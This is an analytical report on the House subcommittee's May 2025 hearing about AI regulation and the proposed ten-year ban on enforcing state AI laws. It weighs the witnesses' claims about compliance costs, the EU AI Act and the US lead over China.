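# The House Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee's 2025 hearings on AI regulation and US leadership

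## The hearings, the witnesses and the proposed ban on state AI laws

In 2025 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held hearings on how the country should regulate artificial intelligence and stay ahead of China. The main hearing, "AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership", took place on May 21. A week earlier the subcommittee's parent committee had voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws, and the hearing became a debate about that ban, which most speakers called the moratorium. The House passed the ban on May 22 as part of a large tax and spending bill, and the Senate removed it from the bill on July 1.

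Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress often preempts state laws when it writes national rules and does not want fifty other sets beside them. The moratorium would have preempted state AI laws first and left Congress to decide later what national rules, if any, should replace them. Most of the disagreement at the hearing stemmed from that sequence.

### The subcommittee and its calendar

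The Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade is part of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It handles interstate and foreign commerce, consumer protection, data privacy, and product and motor vehicle safety, and it oversees the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive business practices. The official transcript, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026), lists 13 Republicans and 10 Democrats on the panel, plus the two leaders of the full committee. Gus Bilirakis of Florida chaired the subcommittee, and Jan Schakowsky of Illinois led the Democratic minority as ranking member.

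At a hearing, members take testimony from witnesses. Each member has five minutes for questions, and members can also add letters and articles to the record and send written questions afterwards. They amend bills and vote on whether to send them on at a separate committee session called a markup, which in this case took place before the hearing.

The subcommittee had begun its year on AI with a hearing on February 12, the subject of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in Manufacturing* (2025). The moratorium appeared three months later. Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025) dates the text to May 11, a Sunday. The full committee started its markup two days after that, on May 13, worked through the night and finished on the afternoon of May 14. The closing vote was 30 to 24, which is exactly how the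 committee's seats divide between Republicans and Democrats. Then came the hearing on May 21 and the House vote on May 22, eleven days after the text first became public. (A sister panel on communications and technology held its own AI hearing on June 4.)

### What the ban covered and what it let through

The ban was subsection (c) of section 43201 of the bill. The version that the U.S. House of Representatives passed provided that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce", for ten years from the day the bill became law, any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". A political subdivision is a county, city or other local body. A state could still have passed such laws, and its existing ones would not have been repealed, but it could not have enforced any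 of them until 2035.

The ban also reached well beyond chatbots. It defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues "a simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" and so materially influences or replaces a human decision. That definition covers software that ranks job applicants and, on its face, an ordinary credit score.

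The exceptions take up more room than the ban itself:

1. A state could enforce a law whose "primary purpose and effect" was to clear legal obstacles out of AI's way, or to streamline licensing, permitting, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so that people could adopt AI more easily. A statute opening a state's highways to driverless trucks would be an example.
2. The law could place no substantive requirement on AI, whether on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes, fees or anything else, with two exemptions. Federal law might impose the requirement. Or it might come from a generally applicable law, meaning one that covers conduct whatever technology people use, so long as that law treated AI the same way as other systems doing a comparable job.
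3. The law could charge a fee or demand a bond only if the amount was reasonable and based on cost, and only if comparable systems without AI faced the same terms.
4. A state could enforce any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty.

The drafters joined the first three conditions with "and" and set the criminal exception apart with "or". Under a literal reading, a civil law that regulated AI survived only if it met all three conditions, including the one about removing obstacles to AI. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired the House's bipartisan AI Task Force in 2024, gave a more generous reading, telling the hearing that states could go on enforcing any law that did not specifically target AI. That is a fair description of the condition about generally applicable laws on its own, but the text joined that condition to the other two. The fight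 over consumer protection would depend partly on which reading was right.

Some of this wording was newer than the hearing. The version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) printed when the bill came out of committee had no exception for criminal penalties and did not mention interstate commerce. A substitute text added both. The Congressional Record's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* shows that the House adopted the substitute automatically when it took up the bill, under the resolution that set the terms of debate. When Kim Schrier, a Democrat and pediatrician from Washington State, warned on May 21 that the ban would keep states from adding protections against AI-generated child pornography, the printed draft still lacked the exception for criminal penalties that was in the version passed a day later.

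### Why a tax bill carried it

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. But under a special budget procedure, the Senate can pass a reconciliation bill by simple majority if it deals with spending, taxes or the debt limit. The 2025 bill dealt with all three, according to the summary in GovInfo's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). Under the Byrd rule, however, senators can object to anything in such a bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and a ban on enforcing state law involves no spending by itself.

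That is the most likely reason section 43201 begins with funding. Subsection (a) gave the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 30, 2034, to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The department was to replace outdated business systems, adopt AI models that would make it more efficient, and strengthen its cybersecurity. The moratorium came later in the same section.

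Obernolte explained the connection differently at the hearing. He said Republicans had first wanted to bring the federal government the productivity gains that private industry was getting from AI, and then realized that it would be "nonsensical" to spend $500 million while a mass of state legislation got in the way. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chairman of the full committee, argued in his opening statement that if state rules held back American AI companies, the tools that federal agencies needed might never be built, or might cost the taxpayer more.

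This is economically possible, but it doesn't adequately explain the text. Neither man named a state law that had held up a federal purchase. The money went only to the Commerce Department, while the ban covered every AI system in interstate commerce, most of which the department would never buy. A clause protecting government suppliers would have addressed Obernolte's worry, and nobody at the hearing explained why the committee had not written one. The procedural explanation better accounts for the pairing of the money with the ban, although the two motives can coexist.

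### The hearing of May 21

The two leaders of the full committee missed the start of the hearing. Both had spent the night at the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of House debate on a bill, arguing over the reconciliation bill that contained the moratorium. John Joyce of Pennsylvania, the full committee's vice chairman, read Guthrie's opening statement, and Schrier read the statement of Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the ranking Democrat. Guthrie arrived later and questioned the witnesses.

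The timing bothered Democrats. Yvette Clarke of New York said she was "a bit perplexed" by it and that it would have been better to have the discussion before Republicans voted to advance the moratorium. Obernolte had already remarked that the hearing predated the markup, evidently meaning that the committee had planned it earlier. He also said he found it interesting to see the hearing become a debate about the moratorium. He may well be right about the planning, but that does not answer Clarke's complaint, because committee members still voted on the ban before hearing these four witnesses on it.

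Republican staff had set out what they wanted from the morning in a memo dated May 19, which the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation* quotes. They posed three questions:

- To what extent is a patchwork of state AI laws undermining American competitiveness?
- How does the EU AI Act, the European Union's AI law, serve as a cautionary tale about overregulation, and what does its effect on innovation teach?
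- What does the United States risk if China deploys AI faster and blocks American efforts to set global norms?

The speakers used "patchwork" to mean AI laws that differ from state to state, all of which a company selling nationwide must obey. The questions were slanted, covering how much damage state laws do but not what those laws protect people from. They also omitted the moratorium, which the committee had approved five days earlier. The witnesses discussed both the protections and the moratorium.

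Sean Heather spoke for the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation, where he runs the work on international regulation. Nearly all of his opening statement was about Europe. He warned that states were copying the EU's approach and might leave the country with a fragmented set of rules, but he did not mention the moratorium until Obernolte asked him whether it was a good or bad idea. Heather replied that Congress should take "a timeout" to discuss the matter at the federal level, and that the Chamber would support a moratorium.

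Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for a moratorium. He told the subcommittee that it would give companies "breathing space" while a national market for AI developed. In his written testimony, as the R Street Institute quotes it, he asked for a "learning period moratorium on excessive AI regulation", but in his spoken testimony he asked for a moratorium on state AI regulation. The bill was closer to the spoken version, since its drafters did not distinguish between excessive state rules and sensible ones.

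Amba Kak, the Democrats' witness, opposed the ban outright. She is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the harms and market power of the AI industry. She said the ban "flies in the face of common sense" because, with so few federal laws in place, it would undo existing state protections and block new ones. She wanted Congress to treat the state laws as a minimum and build on them.

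The fourth witness, Marc Bhargava, is harder to classify than the others. He is a managing director of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has backed more than 800 startups, including the AI companies Anthropic and Mistral. He called a national framework "preferable to a patchwork of State policies" and repeated the point to almost everyone who questioned him, but he also warned that a complete absence of guardrails could do real harm to society and erode public trust. When Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked him about model cards, which are short standardized documents describing an AI model's purpose and limitations, he said the government should require them, as long as the requirement stayed minimal.

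Obernolte described Bhargava's position on the moratorium as "supportive but with some caveats". However, Bhargava did not mention the moratorium in his spoken testimony, and Obernolte did not ask him about it. A person can want one federal rulebook instead of fifty state ones and still not want the state ones suspended before the federal one exists, and several Democrats in the room held roughly that view. On the spoken record, two witnesses backed the moratorium, one opposed it, and Bhargava asked for something the bill did not contain.

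The written submissions divided more sharply. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025) lists 16 items from the Republican majority and 22 from the Democratic minority. Most of the Republican items came from business: chambers of commerce, technology councils, landlords' associations, and a group of startup founders who wrote that they supported a moratorium as "an opportunity for a reset". The Democrats submitted material from consumer and civil rights groups, along with press articles and a law review paper. Six of their items came from state officials or bodies that represent them, including the National Association of Attorneys General and the National Conference of State Legislatures.

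The Republican list includes groups that did not ask for the ban, so the 16-to-22 split is not a count of supporters and opponents. The Arizona Technology Council and its co-signers asked for a national framework and never mentioned a moratorium. The Center for AI and Digital Policy urged the committee to withdraw the preemption proposal.

### From the House vote to the Senate's

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. The tally does not measure support for the moratorium, because the bill also cut taxes and changed Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

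Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, so that a state that wanted the funds could not regulate AI for ten years. This tied the ban to the budget, unlike the House version, which would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws whether or not they were offered federal money. In the last days of June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the period to five years and to exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's likenesses. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the provision.

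Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the one vote to keep it. This was the only time either chamber voted on the moratorium by itself. Cruz, who had spent a month trying to save it, voted to remove it. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

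## The "patchwork" of state laws and what it costs companies

The argument that AI rules should be national came up throughout the hearing of May 21, mostly in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

1. States are producing a great many AI laws.
2. The laws conflict with each other.
3. A company that sells nationwide must comply with all of them, which is expensive.
4. The expense falls hardest on startups.
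5. So the rules should be national.

States have passed many AI laws, and a fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. The evidence is much weaker on whether the laws conflict and how much they cost companies.

### How many laws there are

Guthrie said in his opening statement that state legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills since January, and Thierer, Heather and Obernolte used the same figure. Obernolte also said that Big Tech could cope with "a thousand different State laws", but there were never that many laws, because most state bills are never enacted.

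More than 30 startup founders signed a letter from the AI Salon that gave a lower figure of more than 600 "AI-regulation bills". The letter is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's documents for the hearing. The counts probably differ because they use different definitions of an AI bill. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, uses a very broad one. Its total includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition, according to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, left out bills that only mentioned AI in passing, set up task forces or paid for training. Its report *The State of State AI* (2025) lists 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies, about a fifth of the number quoted at the hearing.

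MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives a final count of 1,208 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which uses a different counting method, counted 159 laws for 2025.

Of MultiState's 144 laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 created no duties, and 22 bound only public bodies. The other 28 put specific duties on private developers (the companies that build AI systems) or deployers (the companies that use them on customers, patients or workers). Most of the 28 are narrow. For instance, Nevada barred utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency, and California required food delivery apps to let customers reach a human. Neither law applies to a startup that sells bookkeeping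 software.

Kak made a similar point at the hearing, saying that about half of all proposed state legislation was on deepfakes and that disclosure to people affected by AI was another common theme. Her deepfake figure was too high for proposed legislation. Of the 1,080 bills in MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), 301 (28%) addressed deepfakes, though the share was close to half (46%) among the laws that states enacted. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) supports her point about disclosure. It found "prohibit" and "disclosure" to be two of the most frequent words in summaries of the proposed bills.

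It is harder to say how many state AI laws are in force today. The closest figure to a running total is MultiState's count of 271 "major actions" by the end of 2025, which includes regulations and executive orders. Brennen counted another 109 laws in 29 states by July 1, 2026. The total of 380 mixes two counting methods and includes measures that haven't taken effect. These figures support little more than a rough estimate of several hundred, a minority of which bind private companies.

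### Whether the laws conflict

Nobody at the hearing named two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time, although Guthrie's statement described the state rules as "conflicting" and Thierer called them "contradictory". When laws merely differ, a company can follow each in its own state or apply the stricter one everywhere. Thierer did point out that bills in different states define "artificial intelligence" differently. Those differences aren't a contradiction, but they are a real nuisance for companies, which have to work out state by state whether a law covers their product.

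State AI laws are similar on some subjects. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits. A developer that complies with the Illinois law has probably done most of what the other two require.

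Chatbot laws are more mixed. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, and Brennen found that most built on the California and New York laws of 2025. They require warnings that the chatbot is not human and steps to address risks such as self-harm. They differ on age checks and parental controls, where Republican-backed bills tend to go further. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) calls the result "increasingly fragmented". A company could build the warnings once, but it would have to choose whether to check ages only in some states or everywhere.

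The clearest example of state laws diverging begins on January 1, 2027, when Colorado and California both start applying rules to automated decisions about people. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. California's rules apply only to businesses already covered by its consumer privacy law, so the same hiring tool could fall under one state's rules but not the other's.

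Engine, an advocacy group for startups, has settled on a more careful version of the complaint. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), it says the central problem is inconsistency across state rules, not any single rule. That claim can hold even if the laws don't contradict each other, as long as the differences cost companies a significant amount of money.

### What compliance costs

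Most of the cost figures in the hearing record come from a letter that Engine sent the day before the hearing. Its footnotes cite a 2021 study by Andrea Renda and colleagues for the European Commission, a 2021 paper by Benjamin Muller of the Center for Data Innovation, and Engine's own 2023 report on state privacy laws. Members and witnesses added two more figures in spoken remarks.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
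|---|---|---|
| 330,000 euros | Complying with one requirement of the EU AI Act | A study that Guthrie and Heather cited without naming |
| Over $200,000 at first, then nearly $80,000 a year | Complying with the EU AI Act | Renda and colleagues, April 2021 |
| Nearly $500,000 at first | Complying with the EU AI Act | Muller, July 2021 |
| $15,000 to $60,000 | Each time a state adds or amends a privacy law | Engine, March 2023 |
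| 40% of IT budgets | European businesses' spending on complying with regulations | A survey in the Wall Street Journal, which Thierer and Fry quoted |

None of these figures measures the cost of an American state AI law. The 330,000 euros may come from the Commission study, but neither man identified its source. The two 2021 estimates came out three years before the EU AI Act entered into force, so they can't reflect its final text. The Act also places its heavier duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and many startups don't build products for those uses. The 40% figure, as quoted, refers to regulations in general.

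Engine's privacy figure is the most relevant, since it at least concerns American companies complying with laws state by state. The letter also says that a seed-stage startup has around $50,000 a month to work with. If such a company faced five new or amended state AI laws in a year, and each cost as much as a privacy law, it would spend between $75,000 (5 × $15,000) and $300,000 (5 × $60,000), or one and a half to six months of its entire budget. The higher amount would take half the money of a startup with a year's funding in the bank, and could put it out of business.

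But that calculation assumes the costs simply add up, which is doubtful. A company can reuse much of its work on the first law, such as its list of AI systems and its customer notices, to comply with the second. States also copy each other, as they have with chatbot laws, and some laws won't apply to the company at all. The total could also be too low, because an AI law might cost more than a privacy law if states demanded different technical tests of the same product. Engine, which produced the estimate, campaigns against the patchwork.

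If one federal law replaced the five state laws and cost as much to comply with as any one of them, the startup would still pay $15,000 to $60,000 and would save $60,000 to $240,000. A stricter federal law would save less.

Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked Heather whether the Chamber had data on what a patchwork of contradictory state laws would cost. Heather cited the 330,000 euros. But according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, he also said it was "very early days" and that he did not know of good data on what it would cost companies to comply with Colorado's law, because these laws were not yet being enforced.

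Data on compliance costs had not improved much by late 2026. In October, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the Chamber, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that Colorado had provided no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost businesses. The complaint is fair, since a state that imposes duties ought to estimate their cost. In December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, released a review of state AI laws. In the announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) warns that inconsistent laws "can increase compliance costs" but gives no amount.

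The other business letters in the hearing record don't supply the missing cost figures. The founders wrote that a 50-state patchwork "will break startups" but offered no figures. The Arizona Technology Council and its co-signers worried about small companies that lacked the resources to navigate different state requirements, but acknowledged that Arizona itself had taken only limited action on AI. Eleven Colorado business groups, including the state's bankers and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, signed a letter that ends with the same sentence as the Arizona letter. The two letters probably started from a common draft, so they are weaker evidence than two independent complaints. Business groups in Maryland, Maine, Nebraska and New York also wrote, as did two national technology trade associations, TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council.

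### Big Tech and the two people in a garage

Democrats repeatedly called the moratorium a giveaway to Big Tech. Obernolte answered that the largest companies were the ones sophisticated enough to handle many state laws, and that he was trying to protect "two innovators in a garage". Bhargava agreed, saying that big companies have "buildings full of lawyers".

Bhargava also said that the digital-asset company he founded, which Coinbase later acquired, had struggled against a larger competitor because it lacked the lawyers and compliance staff to deal with each state separately. This was the only first-hand account of a patchwork that the subcommittee heard. It came from finance, however, where a company often needs a license from each state before it can do business there, a requirement that few AI laws impose.

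Obernolte and Bhargava are right about the arithmetic. A $60,000 compliance bill is more than a month's resources for the typical startup Engine describes, but negligible for Google.

Kak said that many of AI's customers are small businesses, and that without legal protection they are exposed to "snake-oil salesmen" whose products don't work as promised. Small companies that build on a large developer's model also need to know what went into it. When something goes wrong, Kak said, Big Tech lobbyists argue that the smaller firm is responsible, even though it lacks the information to find the cause. A law that makes the developer disclose more would therefore save the smaller firm money.

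Both accounts can be true. A disclosure law may burden a startup that builds hiring software and also protect the restaurant that buys it. Much depends on which companies legislators choose to cover. California's 2025 frontier safety law, SB 53, puts its main duties on large frontier developers, so those duties don't apply to two people starting a company in a garage. Had the moratorium passed, it would have stopped California from enforcing them. That would have benefited some of the largest AI companies, whether or not Obernolte intended it.

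This weakens the last step of the argument. If startups can't afford to comply with fifty sets of rules, one national set would help, but so would exempting small companies from state laws or having states agree on a common text. Supporters of national rules needed to explain why those remedies would be inadequate, but they didn't try to do so at the hearing.

### Colorado's law as a test

Both sides used Colorado as their main example. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a broad AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, covering "high-risk" systems used in consequential decisions about people. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) explains that deployers would have had to set up programs to manage the risks. They would also have had to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, which means automated decisions that unlawfully disadvantage people because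 of traits such as race or disability.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill despite doubts about it. Evans, who had voted against it in the state legislature, read the subcommittee Polis's statement about "a complex compliance regime" for AI developers and deployers. By the hearing, Polis had endorsed the moratorium. Thierer called this buyer's remorse and said that when Colorado officials studied the law after it passed, they could not answer basic questions, such as how to define "deployer" or "consequential decision".

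Most of this criticism is about one law rather than a patchwork of laws. A federal statute with the same unclear definitions would have been just as hard to follow, and would have applied in all fifty states.

Kak denied that the law continued the European model. She said it required baseline disclosures in high-impact settings, as well as impact assessments, in which companies check that their systems perform as claimed. "This isn't radical stuff," she told the subcommittee, adding that state legislators had passed the law against "an army of Big Tech lobbyists".

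Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. After talks on a compromise failed in 2025, the legislature postponed it to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement on April 27, 2026. Governor Polis signed a replacement on May 14. It had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

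The new law applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. From January 1, 2027:

- Developers must give deployers technical documentation covering a tool's intended uses, the categories of data it was trained on and its known limitations.
- Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played.
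- People can ask for correction of wrong personal data and for a human to review the decision.
- Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation first, if a fix is possible.

The outcome supports the criticism from Polis, Thierer and Evans, since Colorado's own legislators gave up on the law with only seven votes against. But the disclosures that Kak defended survived, and the duty on developers to inform deployers is very close to what she asked for on behalf of small companies. The official summary does not list impact assessments among the duties. Colorado also changed the law itself, without a federal moratorium, although it was under pressure from the lawsuit and the Trump administration. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) notes that the administration had singled out the Colorado law in arguing for federal preemption.

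Other states did not follow Colorado's 2024 model. When Heather warned about states copying Europe, he named California, Texas and Virginia as well as Colorado. Virginia's governor vetoed its bill, and Texas enacted its law after legislators had removed many of the duties on private companies. California went ahead with its frontier law and its rules on automated decisions. By mid-2026, Brennen was describing the "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, while states kept passing narrower consumer protections.

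Business groups still object to what Colorado kept. In its October comments, the Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The state has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The law will take effect on January 1 unless a pending challenge from Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

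## Whether state rules would cost the United States its lead over China

Beyond compliance costs, supporters of the moratorium argued that regulation had held Europe back, that American states were copying Europe, and that China was close enough behind that the United States could lose its lead by making the same mistake. They were right that China was close, but regulation only partly explains why Europe fell behind, and nobody at the hearing connected a state law to the gap with China.

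### What "leadership" meant

Speakers meant different things by US leadership in AI. Bhargava mostly meant better models. Heather counted private investment and exports, and put transatlantic trade in services at $475 billion a year, with an American surplus of $75 billion. Bilirakis worried about "the race to write the global AI rule book", meaning whose rules other countries copy. Kak wanted the country to lead with the best products, in a market where firms compete on merit and the public shares the gains.

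A state law can affect one of these without affecting the others. A disclosure rule for hiring software might slow its sales, but it is hard to see how the rule would help a Chinese lab build a better model. The United States also needs rules of its own if it wants other countries to copy them. The moratorium would have left it with fewer, although voluntary standards could have filled part of the gap. Thierer praised the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that had already drawn up standards for managing AI risk.

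### Brussels and Sacramento

Thierer warned that American innovators could get "squeezed" between a "Brussels effect" and a "Sacramento effect". The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined "Brussels effect" to describe how European Union rules spread abroad. The EU market is too large for most global companies to give up, so they often follow its rules everywhere instead of making two versions of a product, and foreign governments then copy the rules. California's large market can spread its rules within the United States in the same way. Thierer used both terms loosely, the first for overzealous European regulation and the second for excessive state and local mandates in general.

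The Sacramento effect doesn't fit well with the complaint about a patchwork, because if companies follow California's rules everywhere, they face one demanding set of rules rather than fifty. Texans may reasonably object to rules made by California legislators they don't elect, but that is a different problem from having to follow conflicting state rules.

Europe is an awkward example for the same reason. Heather pointed out that the EU exists partly to stop its members from creating a patchwork of rules, and he told Obernolte that it would never let them regulate AI by themselves. Europe therefore already has the kind of single rulebook that the Chamber wanted for the United States. If regulation hurt European AI companies, it did so mainly because the rules were strict or clumsy, not because they differed between countries.

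### Heather's case against the EU AI Act

Heather mainly objected that European lawmakers never checked which harms their existing laws already covered. He said that AI is a technology and that laws on products and services don't become obsolete because a product contains it. When Joyce asked about health care, Heather said he wasn't aware of any gap the EU had identified in its rules for medical devices or drugs.

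He also said that the Act classed too many uses as high-risk, because Europe regulates to prevent harms that may be only theoretical. Much of the burden would then fall on the small and medium-sized companies that build tools for nurses, accountants and call centers.

His complaint about trade secrets changed during the morning. In his opening statement, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee records it, he said the code of practice that accompanies the Act was not mandatory but would require companies to disclose sensitive information to regulators, customers, competitors "including China", and possibly the public. When he later answered Guthrie, he said the Act itself would require disclosure to Chinese competitors. The Act requires less than that. Developers of general-purpose models must give regulators technical documentation on request, give more limited information to companies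 that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. A Chinese rival could see the summary, but would have to be a customer to get anything more.

Heather cited a maximum fine of 7 percent of global annual sales, which is correct for practices that the Act bans. The maximum for most other violations is 3 percent.

As an example of overreach, Bhargava cited a clause requiring datasets to be "free of errors". He said he had probably never seen such a dataset in more than a decade of building technology. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act did include that requirement, but the final law applies it only "to the best extent possible", so his criticism was out of date by the time of the hearing.

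### Two European statistics

Bilirakis said that American companies had paid 83 percent of all fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He gave no source. The figure is plausible because a few huge fines dominate the total, including the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. But the figure doesn't show that Europe targets American companies, which run many of the largest online services there and so would pay most of the fines even under neutral enforcement. Less than three weeks before the hearing, the Irish regulator had fined TikTok, which has a Chinese owner, 530 million euros. American companies may also not have paid all the fines imposed on them, since Heather noted that European courts had annulled some and reduced others.

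To show bias, Bilirakis would have needed to compare American and European companies that had committed similar violations. Heather came closest to this comparison when he discussed antitrust law. He said Europe's largest fines on American companies for abusing a dominant position were far bigger than its fines on cartels, which he considers the worst antitrust offense, but he gave no amounts.

The survey figure that Thierer and Fry quoted, 40 percent of European IT budgets spent on compliance, is harder to assess. Neither man said who ran the survey or how it defined compliance, and neither gave an American figure. Banks and hospitals in the United States also spend heavily on compliance, so the 40 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the burden is specific to Europe.

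### Why Europe fell behind

Guthrie said that the US and EU economies were about the same size in 2008 and that the US economy was now about 75 percent bigger. He called Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, "certainly a big part of it". The law took effect in 2018, so it can't explain how the gap grew in the first ten years. Some of the difference comes from Britain leaving the EU and from the euro losing value against the dollar.

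The AI Act's timing also makes it hard to blame for Europe's failure to produce a Google or an OpenAI. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were not due until August 2026. Companies may hold back when they expect a law, but Europe lacked companies of this kind long before the AI Act.

Trahan called the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. Bradford's 2024 law review paper, "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation", makes the same argument in its title. Democrats put the paper in the hearing record, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's list of documents. Trahan said the United States has invested heavily in basic science since World War II, admits talented immigrants, treats bankrupt founders leniently and tolerates risk, while Europe did less of this. She said research suggested that these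 decisions explained Europe's shortage of giant companies better than tech regulation did.

Bhargava agreed with much of that. He said that immigrants or their children had founded 46 percent of Fortune 500 companies, and that Europe's markets are fragmented, with 24 official languages. But he thought regulation was also part of the answer. He said that European AI companies backed by his firm had been asked to audit three models. They sent in the material, waited more than a year and "never really heard back". He estimated that models change every three to six months, so they would have changed two to four times in a year. He named neither the companies nor the regulator, but his account was the best evidence at the hearing that regulation had hurt European AI firms.

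Bhargava's mixed explanation is the most convincing. Even Thierer, who blamed regulation for driving capital out of Europe, said the money had followed workers and firms to America, which makes immigration policy part of his explanation too.

Europe has since conceded some of the criticism. Heather told the subcommittee that the EU was about to reopen the GDPR because the law had gone too far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR and delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal supports Heather's view that Europe legislated before it was ready, but it came before anyone could measure how the Act's heaviest duties affected innovation.

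### Whether the states were copying Europe

Heather warned about states copying Europe, and Kak replied that European law and the state laws "have nothing in common". Both overstated their case. Like the EU AI Act, Colorado's abandoned 2024 law placed extra duties on high-risk systems, but the deepfake laws that made up nearly half of the 2025 total have little in common with the European model.

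Fry asked Heather whether the country risked creating a "permission culture", in which companies need approval before they can innovate. Heather, the hearing's most detailed critic of Europe, said he didn't know that it was at risk of that yet, though he thought the states were heading that way. This was an important concession, since it meant his warning was mainly about future laws.

### How close China is

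Heather's figures for 2024 showed a wide American lead. Private investment in AI in the United States was 12 times China's and 24 times Britain's, and the country produced 40 state-of-the-art models, compared with 15 for China and 3 for Europe. The same numbers appear in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which calls the models "notable", a looser standard. The investment ratio also overstates the American lead because it leaves out government money, and China relies largely on public funding, as Heather said.

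Bhargava saw a much smaller lead. He estimated that many Chinese models were 85 to 90 percent of the way to the best American ones, and said that the United States had four or five leading labs while China generally had two. He mentioned evaluations of models but didn't otherwise explain what the percentages measured, so they can't be converted into a lead in months. The two accounts are compatible, because a country can spend far more and release more models while its best model is only slightly ahead.

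The US lead over China in AI was still small in late 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months for open-weight models, which anyone can download. American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is probably larger than Raschka's figure.

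The United States kept its lead over China through a year and a half in which states enacted some 250 AI laws, which is evidence against the more urgent warnings that state rules would cost it that lead. It doesn't prove the laws harmless, because many don't bind private companies or aren't yet in force, and the lead might have been larger without them.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one suspected reason for China's progress that has nothing to do with state law. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (November 2026) cited an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Bhargava had made a related point at the hearing, saying that much of China's innovation came from copying American technology.

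### The missing link to state law

Thierer said that regulation would weaken the United States against China but did not estimate by how much. In spoken testimony, no witness named a model that a state law had delayed or a company that such a law had driven abroad.

Bhargava described how state rules might cost the United States its lead. He credited startups rather than Big Tech for that lead, and said very few people had heard of OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. If fifty sets of rules kept the next OpenAI from getting started, the country could lose a future leader without noticing. That is possible, but training a leading model now takes enormous computing resources, which Kak said a few large firms control. Even the highest estimate of a startup's compliance costs is tiny compared with the cost of those resources.

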